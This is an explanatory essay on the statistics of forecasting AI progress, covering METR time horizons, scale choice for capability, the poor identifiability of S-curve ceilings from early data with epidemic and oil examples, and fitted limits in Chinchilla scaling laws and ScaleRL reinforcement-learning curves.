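METR's time horizon has no maximum, since a task could take a person a week or a century. But METR can measure long horizons only with long tasks, and the longest of its 228 software tasks takes a person about 30 hours. Only five take 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

In METR's original method, the probability p that a given AI completes a task of human length t follows

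ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The time horizon is the task length at which p is 50%, so its logarithm is α/β. If an AI succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its time horizon lies beyond the data, and estimating it requires extending the fitted curve. If an AI solved every task, the formula would have no finite best fit. A test without long enough tasks therefore produces an unstable estimate or a missing point on the chart, and a reader could easily mistake missing points for a stall.

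With five tasks, solving three instead of two moves the success rate from 40% to 60%. Repeating the runs helps less than it would if their outcomes were independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an AI's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. METR's method, which assumes independent runs and a common slope β for all AIs, predicted about 60%. The human times are uncertain too. Typically about four engineers attempted each task, and for 29% of the tasks METR had to use an expert's estimate instead of measured times.

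Nguyen and Fithian also examined the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They reanalysed results from 26 AIs on the 228 tasks, replacing log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty and can only rise or stay level. They estimated the curve from the AIs' successes and failures.

The conversion curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. An AI needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases cover the same distance on METR's logarithmic chart. On tasks held back from the fitting, the new method predicted success better than the baseline on all 12 of the study's measures.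 Most of the gain in accuracy came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

A bend in a time-horizon chart can therefore come from the tasks. If ability rises steadily, the horizon grows quickly where the conversion curve is flat and slowly where it is steep. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve may have new flat or steep parts beyond the longest tasks available today. A steep part would slow the horizon's growth even if AI systems kept improving at the same pace.

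The study does not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When the researchers plotted their ability estimates directly and rescaled them to fit METR's chart, the two series almost coincided. The flat stretch covers too small a part of the range to change the overall picture much.

### Capability has no natural unit

A more radical criticism applies to every chart of AI capability. Saying that progress is slowing requires comparing the sizes of two improvements, which needs a scale where each step represents the same amount of capability. Degrees Celsius do this for temperature, but maths test scores don't do it for mathematical ability. Someone who gets six answers out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four, so although test results are good evidence of who is better, they are weak evidence of how much better.

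If we know only the order of the models' capabilities, any conversion that preserves that order is equally acceptable. Suppose five successive models have capabilities 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on some scale. Progress appears to accelerate if we square the numbers, which gives 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and to slow if we take their square roots, which gives 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 and 2.24.

Time horizons have a natural unit, the minute, but it measures how long tasks take people rather than the ability of models. METR estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than all progress from the first computer to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is about a fifth as large as the advance from GPT-4 (4 minutes) to Opus 4.5. The logarithmic scale may be better, because the time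 people need may grow exponentially with the difficulty of a task. If so, steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons.

Statistical models of test results don't remove the problem. In the simplest model, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every question by the same factor. This gives a consistent scale for success on the questions, but skill at answering them need not be proportional to general capability. Physicists eventually found a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular thermometer, so AI researchers may one day find a similar scale for capability.

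Many conclusions hold on any scale that keeps scores in the same order, even though the choice of scale can change which way a trend bends. If one model is better than another, it remains better. If the best system hasn't improved for a year, its line is flat on every such scale. The dates at which models pass particular levels don't change either, so one can still say that the best score on SWE-bench Pro took eight months to go from 23.3% to 80.3%, or compare how long two companies took to cover the same range.

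A sudden change of pace also shows up after scores are converted to another scale, provided the conversion is smooth. If progress on one scale abruptly becomes twice as fast, it becomes twice as fast on the other at the same moment, because the conversion multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same factor. A suitable conversion can turn a gradual slowdown into a straight line, however. Even an abrupt change may come from the measure if it occurs where one set of questions replaces another.

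Whether a score has a ceiling can depend on the scale. A score that approaches 100% without reaching it has a ceiling, but its logit grows without limit. The prediction that no AI will ever outperform the best human on a fixed set of tasks doesn't depend on the scale. Its ceiling is a level that someone has reached, and a single AI that did better would disprove it.

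## Why early data do not reveal the ceiling of an S-curve

While an S-curve is still far below its ceiling, its path depends very little on how high that ceiling is. With y for the level, k for the initial growth rate and L for the ceiling, the logistic equation reads

y′ = k · y · (1 − y/L).

The ceiling, L, appears only in the term y/L, which is close to zero while y is small compared with L. If two curves start at 1 with k = 1, and one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1000, their initial growth rates are 0.99 and 0.999, so a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the growth rate by less than 1%.

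| t | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 54.6 |
| 6 | 80.3 | 288 | 403 |
| 10 | 99.6 | 957 | 22,026 |

At t = 2, the curve with the higher ceiling is only 6% higher than the other, but at t = 10 it is almost ten times as high.

Even the 6% gap overstates the evidence, because it assumes the analyst knows k. Normally the analyst has to estimate k from the same data, and a slightly lower k can offset the effect of a much higher ceiling on the early data. A curve with a ceiling of 1000 and k = 0.975 stays within 1% of the curve with a ceiling of 100 from t = 0 to t = 2, then climbs to 945 by t = 10. The blog post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* describes the task as telling apart two exponentials with nearly equal growth rates at the very beginning of their ranges.

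A logistic curve has only three unknowns (k, L and the starting value), so three exact measurements determine it. But even rounding the measurements can make it impossible to recover the right ceiling. The exact values at t = 0, 1 and 2 on the lower curve give a ceiling of 100, while the same values rounded to 1, 2.7 and 6.9 give a ceiling of 52. The rounded values from the other curve, 1, 2.7 and 7.3, grow slightly faster than an exponential, so no logistic curve passes through all three.

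Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the available data can in principle determine it. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* (2023) distinguishes structural identifiability, which concerns perfect, continuous observations, from practical identifiability, which concerns a limited number of noisy ones. If a process is logistic, its ceiling is structurally identifiable, but early data rarely make it practically identifiable.

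### Perfect data can also be uninformative

Real processes need not be logistic, and then the ceiling may not be identifiable even in principle. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, replace the bracket in the logistic equation with a general damping function H(y), the factor by which growth weakens as the level rises:

y′ = k · H(y) · y.

H starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. For a logistic curve H is 1 − y/L, so damping begins immediately, if faintly. An equally valid S-curve has

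H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L),

which stays at exactly 1 until y reaches L/2 and then falls in a straight line to zero. Below half its ceiling this curve is a pure exponential, whatever L is. With k = 1 and a starting value of 1, the version with a ceiling of 100 and the version with a ceiling of 1000 are identical until they reach 50. Infinitely many noise-free measurements below 50 would not distinguish them.

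Early data can fail to reveal the ceiling of an S-curve when the limiting factor has not yet taken effect. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a new technology, which innovators and early adopters buy first. If later customers behave differently, sales to these first groups contain no information about the eventual size of the market.

They also simulated two epidemics in a population where 10% of people belong to one group and 90% to another. In the first epidemic, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group are immune, and anyone who catches the disease becomes infectious after a day. In the second, 10% of the small group and none of the large group are immune, but members of the large group take ten days to become infectious. The case counts coincide for about 18 days and then diverge sharply. A forecaster with 18 days of data should have made the same forecast for both.

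Even perfect data up to the inflection point do not reveal the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues plot curves that follow the same path up to an inflection point at 0.5 but have ceilings anywhere from 0.67 to 1, because the damping on growth then strengthens at different speeds. A logistic curve fitted to the shared path would always give a ceiling of 1, which they call "spurious certainty".

### Early points fix the growth rate, late points the ceiling

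When data are noisy, early points mainly help estimate the growth rate k, and later points mainly help estimate the ceiling L. On the curve with a ceiling of 100, raising k by 10% lifts the value at t = 2 by 20%, while raising L by 10% lifts it by only 0.5%. At t = 10, the same increase in k lifts the value by only 0.3%, while the increase in L lifts it by 10%. Sandberg and colleagues cite a calculation by Daly and colleagues that shows the same pattern in a biological growth model, with the change coming as the curve passes its inflection point.

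*Trying to fit a logistic curve*, a blog post, reports a simulation that favours the forecaster because the data really do come from a logistic curve. The curve has a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at t = 0, and the data include random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The fitting software failed to find an answer with 16 points between t = −5 and t = −2, and again with points up to t = 0. With points up to t = 2, when the curve has reached 88% of its ceiling, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With points up to t = 3, the range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18.

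More measurements of the same early stretch may still not reveal the ceiling. A reader of the post reran the experiment with 10,000 points from the left tail. These points determined the growth rate well, with a 90% interval of 0.91 to 1.01, but left the ceiling poorly determined, because raising the ceiling and moving the inflection point later produces nearly the same left tail.

When a fit does produce an estimate, the estimate is often biased. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates and found that the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real inflection, around t = 20. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, and they report that early estimates of the ceiling also drift towards twice the current level. A forecaster who refits the curve every month may therefore conclude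 each time that growth is about to slow. This matters for AI because *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits S-curves to METR's time horizons and projects an inflection point in the near future.

### Oil and COVID-19

Forecasters of oil production have made this mistake for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. He assumed a bell-shaped curve for yearly production, which is equivalent to an S-curve for the total extracted so far. Many others have since predicted an imminent global peak. Sandberg and colleagues compared these forecasts with the record in 2021 and found that global production had kept rising. Not all of the forecasts came from fitted S-curves, but the forecasters had long data series and a sound reason to expect a ceiling, since oil is finite,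 and they still couldn't locate it.

Logistic forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic failed more quickly. *Prediction of Epidemic Trends in COVID-19 with Logistic Model and Machine Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used data from before 16 June 2020, when the world had just over 8 million cases. According to Sandberg and colleagues, it predicted a peak in late October and a final total of 14.12 million. That is a little under twice the count at the time, which is about where an early logistic fit tends to put the ceiling. By September 2021 the true count was at least ten times the forecast. *Exploratory analysis of COVID-19 propagation using logistic model* (2025) puts the count at more than 772 million by the end of 2023, or 55 times the forecast. Part of the error came from later waves, which a single S-curve cannot represent.

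A real slowdown can also mislead forecasters. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled the Spanish lockdown as a steady flow of people into confinement, where they could not catch the virus, and a return flow of people leaving it. In this model, lockdown always bends the curve of active cases downwards. If the lockdown is strict enough, cases peak and then fall. Otherwise they settle into slower exponential growth, which continues until the virus runs short of people to infect. With typical parameter values from the Spanish data, cases double every 1.7 days at first and eventually every 31 days. A chart of the transition would flatten sharply, although the lockdown had created no ceiling.

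Using data up to 29 March 2020, Castro and colleagues estimated a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April, but the Spanish government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the forecast may have been reasonable for the rules in force when the data ended. More accurate data would not have removed the uncertainty, because very different futures remained possible even when Castro and colleagues fitted their model to error-free simulated data from the growth phase alone.

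### Refitting without the last points

S-curve forecasts can succeed when the data extend well past the inflection point. In *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Epidemic in Asia*, Zhou and Yan (2003) fitted a Richards curve, a logistic curve with an extra parameter that allows it to be lopsided, to the 2003 SARS outbreaks in three cities. From cases up to 14 May, they predicted final totals of 2,595 in Beijing, 1,748 in Hong Kong and 207 in Singapore, which they report were close to the actual numbers. Their fit puts Beijing's inflection point around 30 April, two weeks before the data end. The study appeared in December, after the outbreaks were over, so readers could not see the predictions before the outcome was known.

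An analyst can check whether to trust a fitted ceiling by removing the last few points, refitting the curve and seeing whether the ceiling moves. *SARS Epidemiology Modeling* (Hsieh, Lee and colleagues, 2004) did this for the SARS outbreak in Taiwan, which ended with 346 cases and had its inflection point on 3 May.

| Last day of data | Estimated final total | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | 876 | +153% |
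| 5 May | 205 | −41% |
| 10 May | 253 | −27% |
| 15 May | 334 | −3% |
| 20 May | 342 | −1% |

The estimated ceiling fell by three quarters in the first week, then rose by two thirds over the next fifteen days. A plot of these estimates in early May would have shown that the data did not yet determine the ceiling. By 20 May, almost four weeks before the last case, the estimate had nearly stopped moving. Plotting successive estimates also works as a test of the ceilings that researchers fit to AI training runs.

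The Taiwanese figures also count against a rule of thumb from Sandberg and colleagues, who suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound. On 28 April, five days before the inflection point, the fitted ceiling was two and a half times the actual one. Sandberg and colleagues do expect the rule to fail if strong damping sets in at low levels.

A stable estimate is reliable only while conditions stay the same, as the SARS outbreak in Toronto showed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* (Hsieh and Cheng, 2006) estimated the outbreak's final size from data ending on different dates. With data to 25 March, the fit gave 60 cases, with a 95% interval of 55 to 65. With ten more days of data it gave 141, and by 24 April it had settled at 144, with an interval of 142 to 146. The first wave did end at 144 cases, but one undetected patient had started a second wave,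 and the outbreak reached 249 cases.

Hsieh and Cheng argue that the fitted ceiling gave early warning of the second wave because it began to drift at the end of April. But it rose only from 144.1 to 144.8, well inside the interval, so a forecaster would have had trouble recognising the drift at the time.

### Intervals and rival curves

A forecast of the ceiling is better given as an interval than as a single number, which hides most of the uncertainty. The analyst can find the interval by fixing the ceiling, L, at many values in turn, fitting the other parameters each time, and recording how well the curve fits the data. The interval is the range of L over which the fit is almost as good as the best one, and the data determine the ceiling only if that range is narrow. With early data the interval often has no upper end, because raising L changes the fitted curve less and less, and an exponential,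 which has no ceiling, fits about as well.

The narrow interval for Toronto on 25 March, 55 to 65, missed the size of even the first wave by a wide margin. Such an interval covers the uncertainty within one family of curves and assumes that the family and the error model are right. Analysts should therefore fit other families, such as the Gompertz curve, and compare the ceilings. If two families fit equally well but put the ceiling at 100 and 300, the data do not yet show which is right.

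Choosing the curve family that best fits the data is unreliable. Sandberg and colleagues cite 1998 work by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known curves and found that the quality of the fit was a poor guide to which curve had produced the data. Sandberg and colleagues also report a suggestion from the forecaster Theodore Modis to fit the curve several times with different weights on the points and keep the highest ceiling. Giving recent points more weight usually produces the highest ceiling, since they contain the most information about late behaviour. Keeping the highest ceiling corrects for the tendency to forecast too low a ceiling, but it would have made the Taiwanese estimate of 28 April worse.

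### Knowledge from outside the curve

Outside knowledge can help locate a ceiling that early data do not reveal. An epidemic, for example, cannot infect more people than the population contains. In the simplest epidemic model, where people mix at random, infections start to decline once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught the disease, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. That share is half if R₀ is 2 and two thirds if R₀ is 3. Sandberg and colleagues caution that estimates of R₀ for a new disease are very uncertain early on, when a forecast would be most useful.

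Forecasters who know the ceiling still don't know when the curve will reach it. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* compares several damping functions with the same ceiling and finds that the curves reach it at different times. The post recommends first drawing a pure exponential, then using whatever is known about the cause of the damping to estimate how far the real curve will lag behind it.

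Facts about timing can help to estimate the ceiling. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* examines the mosquito-borne Zika outbreaks of 2015 and 2016 in Brazil. Local mosquito numbers drop to a low level from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016. When the researchers fixed the turning point at an assumed date, the estimated final size stabilized as more data came in. The closer the assumed date was to the true one, the closer this estimate came to the one from the full data.

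Analysts can build less certain knowledge into a fit through a prior, a distribution of the values a parameter could plausibly take, chosen before looking at the data. Readers may mistake the prior for a finding. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and took five noisy measurements before its inflection point. The first three true values were smaller than the typical error. Their prior treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. Over 500 repeats, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they did not know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. They conclude that knowing the growth rate helps.

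The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The prior's average is 1, so a forecaster who ignored all five measurements would have got the ceiling right. The estimates with a known growth rate also varied more between repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.19 instead of 0.14, so a typical estimate was no closer to the truth. An analyst can check how much of an estimate comes from the data by repeating the fit with a different prior, such as one that allows ceilings up to 20.

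### When an exponential is the better forecast

Critics of S-curve forecasts often use an exponential instead, but this also makes an assumption about the ceiling, which is that there is none. An exponential is the logistic curve with its ceiling, L, set to infinity. If growth depends on anything finite, the exponential's error will eventually grow without limit, whereas an S-curve at least has the right general shape.

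Over a short period, though, choosing the right shape of curve matters less than getting the growth rate roughly right. Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve, but a forecaster assumes its current growth rate will continue. The table shows how far the forecast overshoots by the time the predicted value has doubled once or three times.

| Current level as a share of the ceiling | Error after one predicted doubling | Error after three predicted doublings |
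|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% too high | 5% too high |
| 10% | 3% too high | 51% too high |
| 50% | 25% too high | 306% too high |

An S-curve with a badly estimated ceiling can be less accurate than an exponential. Suppose the quantity is at 1% of its true ceiling, but the fitted ceiling is only twice the current level. The S-curve forecast is then 20% too low at the point where the exponential predicts one doubling, and 74% too low where it predicts three. The exponential is much more accurate at that stage, but when the quantity is at half its ceiling, the exponential is much less accurate than an S-curve with a sound estimate of the ceiling.

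An exponential is usually the better short-run forecast when the growth rate has held steady, no outside evidence points to a nearby ceiling, and the fitted ceiling shifts whenever new data are added. An S-curve is better once the data extend well past the inflection point and the fitted ceiling has stabilized, or when outside evidence establishes the ceiling and the current level is already a sizeable share of it. If the growth rate is falling but the ceiling remains uncertain, neither curve is safe, because growth may be slowing without any ceiling. A forecaster can then publish both forecasts and give the date when they will differ by more than the measurement error.

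"Short run" here is measured in doublings, which may take decades or weeks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which models AI systems that improve themselves, makes a similar point about hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date. Something will presumably stop the real process before then. But if the plateau lies many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a hyperbola may fit the process only briefly and still cover a very large range of capabilities. An exponential can also fit a logistic curve over a large range. If a logistic curve starts at 1 and has a ceiling of one million, an exponential with the same starting point and the same k stays within 10% of it until the logistic curve passes 90,000.

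## Ceilings fitted to training curves: irreducible loss and reinforcement learning

Researchers who train AI models also fit ceilings to curves. Unlike a forecaster with a chart of benchmark records, they choose the inputs, hold the training method fixed and can measure a model many times during a run. So if any fitted ceilings in AI are trustworthy, theirs should be.

Language models go through two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and its loss, or prediction error, falls towards a floor. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model's success rate rises towards a ceiling.

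### The floor in the pre-training formula

The best-known floor comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The loss, L, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They describe models and training text from 2022, so they are now of historical interest, but the form of the equation is still in use.

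Chinchilla, the model that the team then built on this analysis, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81.

Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the second model needs a hundred times as much as the first. That halves the distance to the floor, from 0.25 to 0.12, and another hundredfold increase would halve it again. The second calculation also extrapolates far beyond the data, since its model is more than forty times larger than the largest one in the fit.

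The loss approaches E only if N and D both keep growing. If the text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens while the model grows without limit, the loss approaches 1.69 + 0.163, or about 1.85. A developer who runs short of text would see this higher floor first, even though, under the formula, more data would lower the loss further.

### What the constant stands for

Hoffmann and colleagues derive the three terms by comparing three predictors. The first is the best possible predictor for this kind of text, with unlimited size and data, and its loss is E. The second is the best model with only N parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss from its limited size. The third is the model a developer gets after one pass through D tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training.

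Even the ideal predictor has some loss because text is partly unpredictable. If a document records fair coin flips, the best prediction gives each outcome a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per flip. Ordinary writing is less random, but a sentence that begins "She named the dog" still has many reasonable endings. Researchers call E the irreducible loss because neither a larger model nor more training can remove it.

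This interpretation comes from the theory behind the formula. The number itself is a fitted constant, and it depends on the text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) fitted the same formula to runs on C4, a collection of web pages, with the two exponents forced to be equal. Their constants give an E of about 1.87. Computer code is more predictable than web text. On one standard collection, Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 bits per byte for code from GitHub and 0.667 for web pages. A developer could therefore probably lower E by adding more code to the mix, without making the model better at predicting either kind of text.

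### How a second fit moved the floor

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula to part of the same data two years later in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). The original losses were not public, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Their constants differ substantially from the originals.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
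|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Predicted loss at Chinchilla's size | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Distance from there to the floor | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss with ten times the parameters and text | 1.81 | 1.89 |

Under the new fit, Chinchilla has about a third less room for improvement. The old constants predict a loss of 1.81 for the larger model. That loss is just below the new floor, so it is impossible under the new fit.

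The experiments were the same, but the software that searched for the original constants had stopped too early because the team averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. One of the original authors confirmed this. The early stop also made the confidence intervals too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The published constants were also rounded. Using 0.28 for the data exponent instead of 0.2849 makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical training set.

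The two fits' predictions for Chinchilla differ by less than 0.04, but their floors differ by 0.13. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit has a higher floor and a data term that shrinks faster, and within the range of the experiments the two differences largely cancel. Even with hundreds of controlled experiments, it is hard to identify a ceiling from early data. Besiroglu and colleagues give their floor a standard error of 0.03, which assumes that the formula is right.

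An error in E, the formula's asymptote, had little practical effect because developers mainly used the formula to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best model size for a fixed budget is the one at which the slope of L with respect to N is zero. E is a constant, so it does not affect that slope. If α and β are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is nearly the same at every budget. Besiroglu and colleagues put it at around 20, the ratio that the original team had used for Chinchilla.

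More recent work casts doubt on the formula's long-range forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on runs that used more compute than the runs in the fit, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. In *Skaling* (2026), a rival formula fitted one large set of runs only slightly better, with an R² of 0.998 against 0.995 (a value of 1 means a perfect fit). But when both formulas were fitted to an L-shaped selection of those runs, the rival's error far outside the fitted range was about a sixth of the old formula's. The old formula remains common. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still fits its five constants, and notes that this requires good results across a broad grid of model and data sizes, which is more demanding than fitting loss against compute alone.

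### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on ability

Even if the floor were known exactly, it would only limit how well a model can predict text on average, which is a poor measure of particular skills. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a model raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%. The loss on each of them falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0045. A chart of the loss would hardly show the change, although the model has gone from almost always failing at these problems to usually solving them.

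Chinchilla itself is a milder example. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with Gopher, an earlier model four times its size trained with the same compute. On 19 collections of text, Chinchilla's prediction error was typically about 4% lower. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly and Gopher answered 60.0%, so Chinchilla made 19% fewer mistakes. The true gap in text prediction may be smaller than 4%, because Chinchilla had trained on four times as much text and was more likely to have seen some of the test passages.

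If an exam score depended only on loss, a floor on loss would put a ceiling on the score, but that ceiling could be 100%, as it is in Fogelson and colleagues' model of benchmark scores. A predictor whose loss had fallen to E would be extraordinary by human standards. It would predict the last line of a proof, or a chess master's next move, as well as is possible from the preceding text.

If each halving of the remaining distance to the irreducible loss takes about a hundred times as much compute, pre-training on the same kind of text still becomes an expensive way to improve a model, whatever the improvement is worth. But developers can also train a model on tasks other than text prediction, and the irreducible loss does not apply to success at those tasks.

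### An S-curve for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning the limit is a ceiling on the success rate. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) after C units of training compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises around that point. A and B are unrelated to the constants of the same name in the pre-training formula. The curve is exactly logistic when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

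The experiments took over 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers set aside 1,000 problems, and the model attempted each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. The average pass rate from each round gave one point on the curve. When fitting the curve, the researchers left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, because the pass rate rises almost in a straight line at first and only later follows the S-curve.

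They first changed one training choice at a time in short runs, most of about 4,000 GPU-hours, and then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. A recipe is the fixed set of choices behind a training curve, such as the algorithm, data, model size and numerical precision. They tested ScaleRL by undoing each choice in turn in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. In the largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then continued the run to 100,000. The later points lay close to the extended curve.

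The forecast succeeded, but it was easier than the headline figure suggests. The run's fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. On that curve, the model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore tested a predicted rise of at most three percentage points. For the shorter runs, the researchers fitted curves up to 8,000 GPU-hours and extended them to 16,000. If those runs resembled the standard ScaleRL run, they were also about 90% of the way up when the forecast began. S-curve forecasts of epidemics also work at this late stage.

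### Changes that raise the fitted ceiling

One of the largest changes to the fitted ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61, came when the researchers used more precise 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer. During training, one program generates the model's attempts and another updates the model. The two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and each update depends on the ratio between them, so small discrepancies can distort what the model learns. The 0.52 ceiling therefore reflected a rounding problem rather than the limit of the model or of reinforcement learning.

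Even this effect depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed the fix from the complete ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model reached almost the same ceiling, apparently because the other choices had made training less sensitive to the discrepancies. The fix still helped a larger model.

Other changes raised the ceiling of ScaleRL itself.

| Version of ScaleRL | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Fitted ceiling, A |
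|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Longer reasoning and answers | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches of attempts per update | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |

Scout consists of 16 sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. It passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, though its pre-training had taken more compute.

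A training recipe that leads early can end lower. By 10,000 GPU-hours, the standard version had made 93% of its total gain and the version with longer answers only 44%, yet the version with longer answers eventually overtook the standard one. A developer who compared them early and kept the leader would have chosen the one with the lower ceiling. Comparing large and small batches shows the same pattern.

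Small differences between ceilings are hard to interpret. Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times from scratch and found that the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 either way, so they adopted a margin of error of 0.02. Their paper is inconsistent about the method for coordinating the two programs. The abstract lists it among the details that barely affect the ceiling, but an appendix describes it as one of the few choices that do affect it.

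Some runs flattened for a different reason. When the model's reasoning grew too long, the system cut it off before it reached an answer. In runs with the standard batch size, training typically became unstable once this happened to 10–15% of attempts, and performance got worse and did not recover by itself. The last few points of such a curve could look like a ceiling even though the run has not reached the ceiling in the formula.

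The ceiling also depends on which test is used. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

### One run, three ceilings

An appendix to the ScaleRL study shows how much the choice of curve matters. Pre-training researchers usually fit a power law plus a constant, here R = A − D/C^B, where D is now a fitted constant. Khatri and colleagues fitted both this curve and their S-curve to different stretches of the 100,000 GPU-hour run.

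| Curve | Data used (GPU-hours) | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 |
| S-curve | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 |
| S-curve | 0 to 100,000 | 0.655 |
| Power law | 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 |
| Power law | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 |

The first and fourth rows use the same points, but one curve predicts that the model will never solve much more than 64% of the problems, and the other predicts that it will eventually solve them all. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so the fitted ceiling of 1.0 may simply reflect that limit.

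The two curves disagree because of the early data. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the run's pass rate first steepens, then climbs almost in a straight line, and finally flattens. A power law of this kind flattens throughout. To stay close to a long, nearly straight climb, it needs a very small exponent, which puts the ceiling far above the data, as in the curve 1000(1 − x^−0.01), which is hard to tell from a logarithm. Dropping the points before 5,000 GPU-hours removes some of the early steepening and lowers the fitted ceiling from 1.0 to 0.74.

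At high compute the disagreement disappears. When C is much larger than C_mid, the S-curve is approximately

R ≈ A − (A − R₀)(C_mid/C)^B,

which is itself a power law plus a constant. Khatri and colleagues report that a power law fitted only to late data, such as the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, finds the same ceiling as the S-curve. That agreement is better evidence for a ceiling near 0.65 than the stability of either curve alone.

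They call the estimate of 1.0 "clearly incorrect", and for this run the later data support them. An analyst who stopped at 50,000 GPU-hours would have had less evidence, but could still have noticed that dropping the earliest points moved the power law's ceiling by 0.26 and left the S-curve's unchanged. That was a reason to doubt the power law, but choosing between the curves still required a judgement about which shape reinforcement learning follows. The fitting procedure also tried ceilings only from 0.45 to 0.80, so it could not have returned a higher value or reported that the data implied no upper limit. The estimate of 0.645 is well inside that range, so the limit did not determine it, but it could have for a run with less data.

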